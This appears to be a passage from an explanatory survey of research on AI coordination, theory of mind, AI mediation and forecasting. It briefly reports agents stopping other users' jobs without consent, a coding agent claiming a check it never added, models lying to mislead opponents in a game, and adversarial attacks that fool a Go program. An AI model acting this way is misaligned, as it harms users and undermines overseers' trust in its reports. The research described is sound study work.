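One copy of the model with all the facts can usually solve these puzzles, so pairs fail mainly because of how they handle the information. Sun and colleagues looked for four faults in the conversations: stating something that neither half of the puzzle supports, not asking the partner for a missing fact, not combining the two halves before answering, and accepting an answer without checking it. Two-thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these faults.

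In one case, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route across a street map. One of them swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on its half, so it reported walls where there were none. The other copy had no walls on its half to compare with the list. It corrected some of the coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around them. The first copy's error was about the world, but the two copies could have caught it in their conversation.

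Telling the models to avoid all four faults recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, plus or minus 14 points. The models did not change, so a missing ability cannot explain that part of the loss.

### Writing code together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, working on its own copy and sending messages to its partner. The two features were compatible, but most tasks involved overlapping code. The researchers then merged the agents' changes and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

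In a smaller trial, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some decline is natural if each extra agent adds another feature that can go wrong. But if each agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 57 per cent of three-agent groups and 47 per cent of four-agent groups would succeed. The actual rates were well below that, so the larger groups had an additional problem.

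Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly improve success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. In one example, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly described what it was doing and the other carried on as if it were not. This is a failure to model the partner, since the other agent already had the information. Another 26 per cent were failures of communication, such as an unanswered question. In the remaining 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent reported adding a check that was missing from the merged code, and its partner could not tell because it could not see the first agent's copy of the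 software. Fifty cases are too few for the percentages to be precise, but they make it unlikely that poor programming was the main problem.

### A world with unfamiliar rules

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) tested models in a survival game where teams of three explore, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target in the same turn. In others, one agent has a limited time to finish what another started. The researchers scored these tasks and ordinary progress separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. The table shows the results on the hardest setting.

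| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Three people | 24.4 | 18.9 |

The three people were the study's authors and knew the game well, so their score is not typical of people. It is also not the best they could have done, because they played only one session at this setting and stopped after 455 of the 10,000 available turns.

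GPT-5.4 came close to Gemini in ordinary progress but earned less than a quarter of Gemini's coordination reward. A general inability to understand the game would have lowered both scores. Knowledge of the world still mattered, however. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 8.8 on coordination when given the rules for joint tasks and markers on the relevant targets, but only 0.7 when given just an explanation of the underlying game. An agent cannot arrange for two players to strike a rock together if it does not know that the rock requires two.

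Communication made a large difference here, unlike in CooperBench. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma's from 8.8 to 3.8. The two results may differ partly because a short message naming a target and a turn is enough for many of these tasks, while two programmers have to agree on a whole design. Gemini was more likely than Gemma to use messages to arrange timing.

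Reasoning also helped in the survival game, although it had not helped in the Amsterdam and Nottingham games. Gemini's coordination score fell to 9.7 with reasoning at the lowest setting. Planning helps in the survival game because agents have to gather materials and reach the right place before they can act together, whereas two players who only have to name the same year have nothing to plan.

Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams of different models. All six coordinated worse than the same models did, on average, when playing with their own copies. The overall difference was 3.3 points, although the mixed teams usually made more ordinary progress. The models again seem to coordinate partly because they are alike, which is a poor basis for working with people or with another company's agents.

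### One agent for each person

Agents increasingly interact because their users share something, such as a budget or a calendar. Researchers had previously studied sharing mainly as a game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites GovSim, a 2024 test of whether agents use a common resource sustainably, as the boats in the fishery example must, and CoopEval, a 2026 test of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. Both score the payoffs in a game, while *Worse Together* examines what the users would get. It compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each agent serves one person, using recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

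In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. An Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 30 per cent for a team of Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages and 7 per cent for a team that could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

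Unlike fishers, the agents did not have to work out how the resource behaved, because the budget was fixed. The main difficulty seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent to the Claude teams and told it to rank the jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a good result for the group could leave a user worse off without their consent. The researchers, who worked with Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a Claude model to determine what counted as consent and did not check its judgements against people's.

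A second setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to fit in urgent patients the same day by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.2 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 84.6 per cent. But in 80 per cent of the Opus 5 teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, and in 57 per cent of the failures, the agent handling the booking had them when it last acted. These booking agents gave too little weight to the urgency, often booking the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

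More explicit instructions fixed most of this. The researchers told the agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a coordinator without these instructions.

In a third setting, personal assistants placed a group order, and one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of cases, the request was sent to the ordering agent before it committed to the order. But agents often ordered before reading their messages, so the request was in the text they were working from in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that prevented an agent from ordering while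 it had unread messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent when the researchers reran the same cases without the check.

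## Predicting people and mediating between them

Researchers have also tested how well language models predict people and mediate between them. Both tasks depend on accurate forecasts, but a mediator must win people's consent as well.

### What most people find appropriate

Adults know without being told that laughing is fine in a bar and risky at a job interview. Norms like this help strangers coordinate. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to produce 555 scenarios. Each of 555 American participants rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each scenario.

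GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer to the group's averages than any participant's own ratings. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. The table also shows the results with the estimates rounded to whole numbers, since participants could only give whole-number ratings.

| | Average error | People outperformed | People outperformed, after rounding | Error on reading in church |
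|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% | −3.70 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% | +1.62 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% | −4.08 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% | −1.51 |

GPT-5 followed the pattern of the ratings most closely, with an R² of 0.91 against 0.89 for GPT-4.5, but its average error was larger than GPT-4.5's. This can happen when a model's predictions rise and fall with the ratings but are consistently too high or too low.

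Some errors were large. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, and that the models treated reading as a private distraction from the service. GPT-4.5's worst error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 and it estimated at 3.02. The newer models came much closer on waving. All four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, perhaps because films and novels contain so much of it. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the worry about grounding, because in each case the model may have learned how people write about a place instead of what they do there.

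The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because participants rated how appropriate they found each behaviour, while the models estimated the average rating. Suppose half of the participants rate a behaviour 8 and half rate it 2. A model that answers 5, the average, has no error, while every participant is off by 3, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that a rating of appropriateness is mainly a report of a shared norm, so each participant was in effect estimating the same thing as the model. This is partly right, since a person who hates singing can still know that it is fine at a football game, but the ratings still reflect some personal disagreement. A fair test would ask people to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest. Without that test, we know that models can estimate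 American averages accurately, but not whether they do it better than most Americans could.

An accurate average may also be a poor guide to any particular person. In the example, the average is 5, but nobody chose it. Someone deciding whether to bring a dog to a friend's family dinner wants to know whether the friend would choose 8 or 2.

### False beliefs and transparent bags

Predicting what a particular person will do often depends on knowing what she is mistaken about. The two walkers, for example, met at the station because both wrongly believed that their club always met there. Psychologists test for this ability with the false-belief task, which Keller and Eisenmann trace to a 1983 study by Wimmer and Perner. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it.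 The right answer is the original place, so the child has to set aside her own knowledge of where the object is. Children usually learn to do this between the ages of four and six.

GPT-4 did well on false-belief tests. Kosinski (2024) had a research assistant write forty new ones, so that the model could not have memorised them, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that it matched adults, though their false-belief tests came from published studies that were probably in its training data.

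By then, Ullman (2023) had shown that small changes to the tasks could undo this performance. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many tasks in their original form but failed them after changes like this one.

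Pi and colleagues (2025) examined such errors more closely and concluded that many came from misunderstanding the world rather than minds. The models had not inferred that someone looking at a transparent bag sees what is in it. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. This is a reasonable defence of the models' grasp of belief, but it also gives some support to the view that predicting people requires understanding the world. People's beliefs depend on what they can see and hear, so a system that misses the fact that a transparent bag shows its contents will also be wrong about what someone looking at it believes.

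Wording also affects how well both people and models do on these tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 open models short stories that ended with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the", and compared the probabilities of the two possible locations as the next word. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks". Larger models were more accurate, but even the largest tested were small by 2026 standards, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading systems.

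### Stating a belief and acting on it

A coordinator usually has to act on what people believe rather than state it. For example, it should warn a friend that the café has closed only if she doesn't already know. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested this with stories in which one character asks another something like "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, and the best response depends on which of them knows this. GPT-4o-mini, a small model tested in November 2024, often chose actions that ignored the characters' beliefs.

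A much broader test gave a better result. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had 28 models play a text game between two teams of two. Players walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end of a turn, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the model can tell another player something or ask for information, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without a penalty. If its teammate wrongly thinks the bag holds an apple, telling her the truth loses half a point but lets her earn a full one, whereas if she is already right, the half point is wasted.

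When they had to act immediately, without writing out any reasoning, all the models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones did as well as people at tracking what others knew. In Ackerman's further tests, the more successful models were right 64 per cent of the time when they had to distinguish a teammate's true belief from a false one by choosing an action, where guessing would give 50. Their typical mistake was to tell the teammate something she didn't need to hear. When asked directly what the teammate falsely believed, they were right 99.7 per cent of the time. When a list of who knew what replaced the story, they chose the right action 97 per cent of the time. So the models could report the belief, and could act on it once it was written down, but they often failed to work it out and act on it in one step.

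Written reasoning largely removes the problem, since it lets a model produce that list itself. The best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks when they reasoned in writing. One task required a model to notice that an object might have moved while the model's own character was out of the room, and to ask if so. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance on this task. An assistant with this weakness would confidently send its user to a café that had closed since the assistant last checked.

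Ackerman tested only ten people, all volunteers from online groups interested in AI alignment, and he uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear and possible. The game also allowed lying, and models that reasoned were more willing to give up half a point to mislead an opponent who had the right answer, although the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. A mediator that can track what each side believes also has most of the abilities it needs to deceive them.

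In longer games, players must also keep up with someone who is adapting to them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tried to anticipate the employee over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 when it chose its moves directly, and 27.8, also about as much as people, when the researchers first made it predict the employer's move.

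Sohail and colleagues attribute such gains to better reasoning about the opponent, but that can't fully explain them. Only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were at chance level and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, yet both models earned much more when they had to predict. Players who switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the instruction to predict may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than people.

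By early 2026, leading models that reasoned before answering could track other players' beliefs in short text games and act on them. These games state exactly who was in the room and what a person there can see. Outside a game, working out who saw what is often the hard part. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026 on Ullman's alterations.

### Negotiating with a plan

In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they are free to break their promises. Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning program. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose Cicero's moves in response. The language model wrote messages that fitted the plan, and other programs removed messages that made no sense or would have damaged Cicero's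 position. In 40 games against people in an online league, Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero's language model therefore did not have to work out a strategy from the conversation alone. The planner modeled only the moves the other players might make on the board, but this was enough for the game. Unlike a mediator, who is supposed to be neutral, Cicero negotiated to win.

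### Drafting a statement for a group

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by Google DeepMind. It helps small groups, usually of five, agree on a statement about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winners. Members rank these themselves, criticise the top one, and then vote on revised versions.

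The system's voting method favours compromises. Suppose there are three drafts, "lower the age", "keep it at 18" and "try 16 in local elections first". The system predicts that two members would most like to lower the age and two would most like to keep it, with the trial as second choice for all four. Only the fifth member would put the trial first. The trial still wins, because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two in a direct comparison. The method also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

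The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member in each of 75 groups of six to write statements for the other five, with a possible bonus if the group preferred them. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the person's 44 per cent. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this comparison left out the stage where members criticise a draft. The machine's statements were also longer, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

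To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average after the discussions. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the average rise equals one person joining the majority in every five discussions. When other groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, their agreement did not change. The machine may not account for all of the difference, because the researchers saw similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK, although views on Brexit did not change.

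The machine needed little general knowledge to do this. It used versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, trained further on participants' judgements. These versions predicted those judgements better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had no such training. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated vote contributed most to the statements' success. The machine needed to predict which sentences these people would accept, a much narrower task than understanding the issue of the voting age.

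This narrowness is a drawback because the machine does not check facts. If the five captains in the fishing example all believed that their lake could support a catch of 60 tonnes a month, the machine might draft an excellent statement in favour of 60 tonnes that they would all endorse, even though fishing at that rate would eventually exhaust the lake's fish.

### Larger groups

Later work has mostly proposed extensions of this experiment. In the 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But each stage could lose minority views. If every stage followed its majority, six people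 at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people, could decide for all 1,000. Random seating would make this very unlikely, and the machine does not simply follow majorities. In the original experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues agree that the scheme needs testing.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, on the grounds that people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. This would remove a safeguard of the Habermas Machine, where group members vote on the statements themselves and can reject one if the system has misjudged their views. If a representative misjudges the person it speaks for, that person may never find out.

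### A go-between for rivals

Participants in these experiments had no reason to hide their opinions, but some proposals for AI mediators are meant for rivals, who often do. Suppose two companies would each delay a risky product if the other did, but neither wants to be the first to admit it. Each could describe its real conditions to a language model in ordinary words ("six months, if they also stop testing, but we must be able to fix faults"). The model would look for terms that satisfy both and, if it found none, report only that no deal is possible. It could run on protected hardware that certifies which program is running and hides the messages even from the computer's operator. The companies could have everything deleted afterward, which is impossible with a human mediator's memory.

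This might be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, because a credible message that both are willing to delay could give each enough confidence in the other to do so. But if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would break the agreement however well the mediator understood them, unless somebody could detect and punish violations.

Secrecy doesn't make the parties honest either. Suppose the seller would accept 90 for her boat and the buyer would pay 100. If both tell the mediator the truth and it splits the difference, the price is 95. If the seller claims her limit is 96 and the buyer is honest, the price is 98, so she gains 3 by lying. The mediator could instead fix a price of 95 before hearing from them and ask each privately whether they accept. Neither could then change the price by lying, but if the buyer's true limit were 94, the sale would fail even though any price from 90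 to 94 would suit them both. Even an answer of "no deal" reveals information about the other side's limit. A seller who claims 98 and hears that no deal is possible learns that the buyer, if he was honest, would pay less than 98. If she may try again, she can lower her claim until a deal is possible.

Critics can therefore argue, correctly in the case of the prisoner's dilemma, that rivals lack trust and enforcement, and that a mediator with a better understanding of them would not supply either. This does not hold in general, because whether rivals have reason to trust a mediator can depend on how well it understands each of them. Certified hardware can prove which model ran, but not that the model was even-handed. Tessler and colleagues point out that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. A mediator that understood one side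 less well would tend to offer it worse terms, and that side would be right not to trust it.

Legitimacy is a separate obstacle. Tessler and colleagues recall that the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating donated kidneys, as patients, doctors and others argued over them. Both doctors and patients praised the result. An AI system might have proposed the same formula in an afternoon, but it is not clear that patients would have accepted it, since part of what they valued was being heard. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show participants what an AI mediator can produce, so some of them might change their minds after trying one. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the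 human relationships that deliberation depends on. The Habermas Machine leaves out these relationships because its participants never speak to each other.

### Endorsement and persuasion

A system trained to win approval can get the same approval score by stating what people already accept, by changing what they think, or by writing something so vague that everyone reads their own view into it. Tessler and colleagues warn that the last of these could happen in large groups.

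Participants' own reports suggest that the Habermas Machine often expressed people's existing views better than they had themselves. In 60.3 per cent of cases, participants said that the discussion had not changed their view, and in 66.6 per cent they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. Both must have been true in at least 26.9 per cent of cases, though the machine may have changed some of these participants' views without their noticing.

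In the 2024 study, Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that the statements steered people. They found no relation between how far the statements leaned to one side and the direction in which people's views moved, which is some evidence against crude bias. But a statement can also persuade by its tone or by leaving out an awkward argument, and measuring which side it favours would miss both.

Deliberation would be pointless if it never changed anyone's mind, so changing minds isn't wrong in itself. The change is acceptable if the person would keep her new view after learning how the statement was produced and what it left out. Researchers could test this by showing participants the original opinions and the rejected drafts afterwards, and asking for their views again a month later. In the 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard, which is to show people the system's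 predictions of how they will rank the drafts and let them correct those predictions.

Some critics think that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not say deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. The 2024 study acknowledges that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A mediator for the two companies could less easily settle for such a statement, because the companies have to decide whether to delay. If the mediator talked one company into terms that its managers regretted a week later, they would have more reason to break the agreement than if the terms had been better.

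## When a system that understands differently can reliably outperform people

A system can do better than people on average and still do much worse in the cases where people most need it. Suppose a machine picks the right meeting place in 98 per cent of ordinary situations and 20 per cent of unusual ones, while a person does so in 90 and 80 per cent. If one situation in twenty is unusual, the machine is right 94.1 per cent of the time overall and the person 89.5. The two are equally accurate when about 12 per cent of situations are unusual. If someone who wants the meeting to fail can make every situation unusual, the machine is right only 20 per cent of the time.

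Which of the two is better therefore depends on who or what selects the cases. The taxi network found valid routes 99 per cent of the time, but its success rate fell by almost a third when each turn carried a 1 per cent chance of a detour.

### Forecasts that nobody could have memorised

The best evidence of machines outperforming people outside the laboratory comes from forecasting. Epoch AI points out that the answers cannot be in a model's training data if the events have not happened yet. Many forecasting questions also concern what people will do, such as whether an American state will restrict data centre construction.

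On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on an online forecasting platform, for the first time. Hundreds of people and programs had entered. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

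A single win is weak evidence, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says the Cup has about fifty questions a season and warns that luck plays a large part. If 500 people each guessed the results of fifty coin tosses, there would be about a four-in-five chance that at least one of them would get 35 or more right. The Cup's entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters.

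Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. For each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60 per cent and the Pros 75, the bots score −22.3. A score of 0 means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season, and the last column converts it into a ratio of probabilities.

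| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89.3% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91.5% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 83.8% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 81.8% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The Pros' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

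*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) shows that in the spring the Pros gave the better forecast on 64 per cent of the 99 questions. The bots nearly caught up on average because they won many of their questions by larger margins. With so few questions, the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37.

Ninety-nine questions also provide little evidence about forecasts of rare events. Suppose the bots give an event a 1 per cent chance and the Pros give it 5 per cent. The bots gain 4.1 points each time the event doesn't happen and lose 161 when it does. Over forty such questions with one surprise, the teams would finish almost level, but the bots would look consistently better until the surprise. Even if all 99 questions had concerned events with a true probability of 1 per cent, the chance that none of them happened would have been 37 per cent. The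 theorem about agents and world models has a similar limitation, since its bound allows a competent agent to treat a rare event as impossible.

### Parity with the superforecasters

Researchers have also compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

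ForecastBench combines questions that software generates from databases, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets. Its scores are based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench converts this to a scale on which a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 50 per cent and one with perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

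The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus's Pros win "by a large margin" is no longer true after the two 2026 seasons.

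Good Judgment's other complaint is more relevant to understanding. ForecastBench shows systems the current market price, and an earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies the price relies on the judgement of traders, much as the player in Block's example relied on the skill of two chess grandmasters. Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 26 would appear to succeed by luck alone. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none had beaten it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so the human experts had not demonstrably beaten the price either.

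The Financial Times compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market stayed in the low nineties. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, so the superforecasters' forecast was better, but Metaculus's scoring rule deducts infinitely many points for a 100 per cent forecast that turns out wrong. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, too few for the comparison to show how often such confidence is justified.

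### A different way of forecasting

The bots can do well without copying prices. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a system that read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such a system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. He thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's because it hasn't learned from living how things tend to go. But he has come to believe that people often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

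If he is right, a different kind of understanding is roughly enough for forecasting. The system compensates for poor intuition with thorough research. Developers can also test it on a past event, such as an election, by giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and repeat the test. They can't do this with people who already know the outcome.

This advantage may not extend to other kinds of questions. A conditional forecast estimates, for example, how likely a fishing agreement is to survive if one captain leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there believed the systems had improved but remained below the best superforecasters. A causal forecast is harder still. The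 captain might leave because the agreement was already failing, so a high chance of collapse after she leaves would not show that her departure was the cause.

Mediators and rule designers need conditional and causal forecasts most, because they have to choose between possible actions. The institute has started to study these forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what the change caused, which they can't do with a real fishing agreement. Forecasts over many years are also largely untested, because researchers would have to wait years for the answers.

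### Losing to a weaker player

Go is the clearest case of a game in which an AI system outperforms people on average but not reliably. Players place black and white stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. By 2023, the program KataGo played far better than any human. That year, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general.

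In the winning strategy, the opponent lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a large part of the board at once. Human experts could learn the strategy and win consistently without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that the researchers had not trained it on.

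Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had trained it on positions containing such rings, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 per cent of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, after which a new attacker won 81 per cent. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was the problem, but an attacker won 78 per cent of games against it. The defences worked against the attacks the programs had trained on, but new variations on the ring usually beat them.

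People have weaknesses of this kind too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Nobody concludes that people don't understand length. The attacker in Go also had an advantage that no human opponent gets, because it could play as many practice games as needed against an unchanging copy of KataGo. Someone who could do the same with a copy of a Go champion might find some strange mistakes.

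But a person who has measured the lines can rely on the ruler instead of her eyes. KataGo can also look ahead at possible continuations, but it uses the same network to judge where they lead. A beginner who knows the rule for capturing can count the empty points around a ring, whatever its shape. KataGo therefore seems to lack a way of judging whether a group is safe that works for rings as well as for ordinary shapes. It could still have a superb grasp of the rest of the game, but its wins in ordinary games were a poor guide to how it would do in these.

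To be reliable, an AI mediator must resist deception even when the deceiver has an unfair advantage. A dishonest seller may be able to practise on the same model at home for as long as she likes. If she finds a trick, it may work in every negotiation that uses the model, whereas a trick that fools one human mediator may fail with the next.

### When errors coincide

Identical copies also lose one of the main benefits of working in a group. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question and go with the majority. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or if all three are (0.1³ = 0.001), so it errs 2.8 per cent of the time. A model that errs 5 per cent of the time is more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their majority vote.

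| Who decides | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One person | 10% |
| One model | 5% |
| Three copies of the model making identical errors | 5% |
| Three people with independent errors | 2.8% |
| Two people and the model, all with independent errors | 1.9% |
| Three models with independent errors | 0.7% |

Two people do better with the model as a third member than with another person. This would be true at any error rate below 10 per cent, provided that the model's errors are independent of theirs. A system that understands things differently may be a useful member of a group because it is more likely to make different mistakes from the other members.

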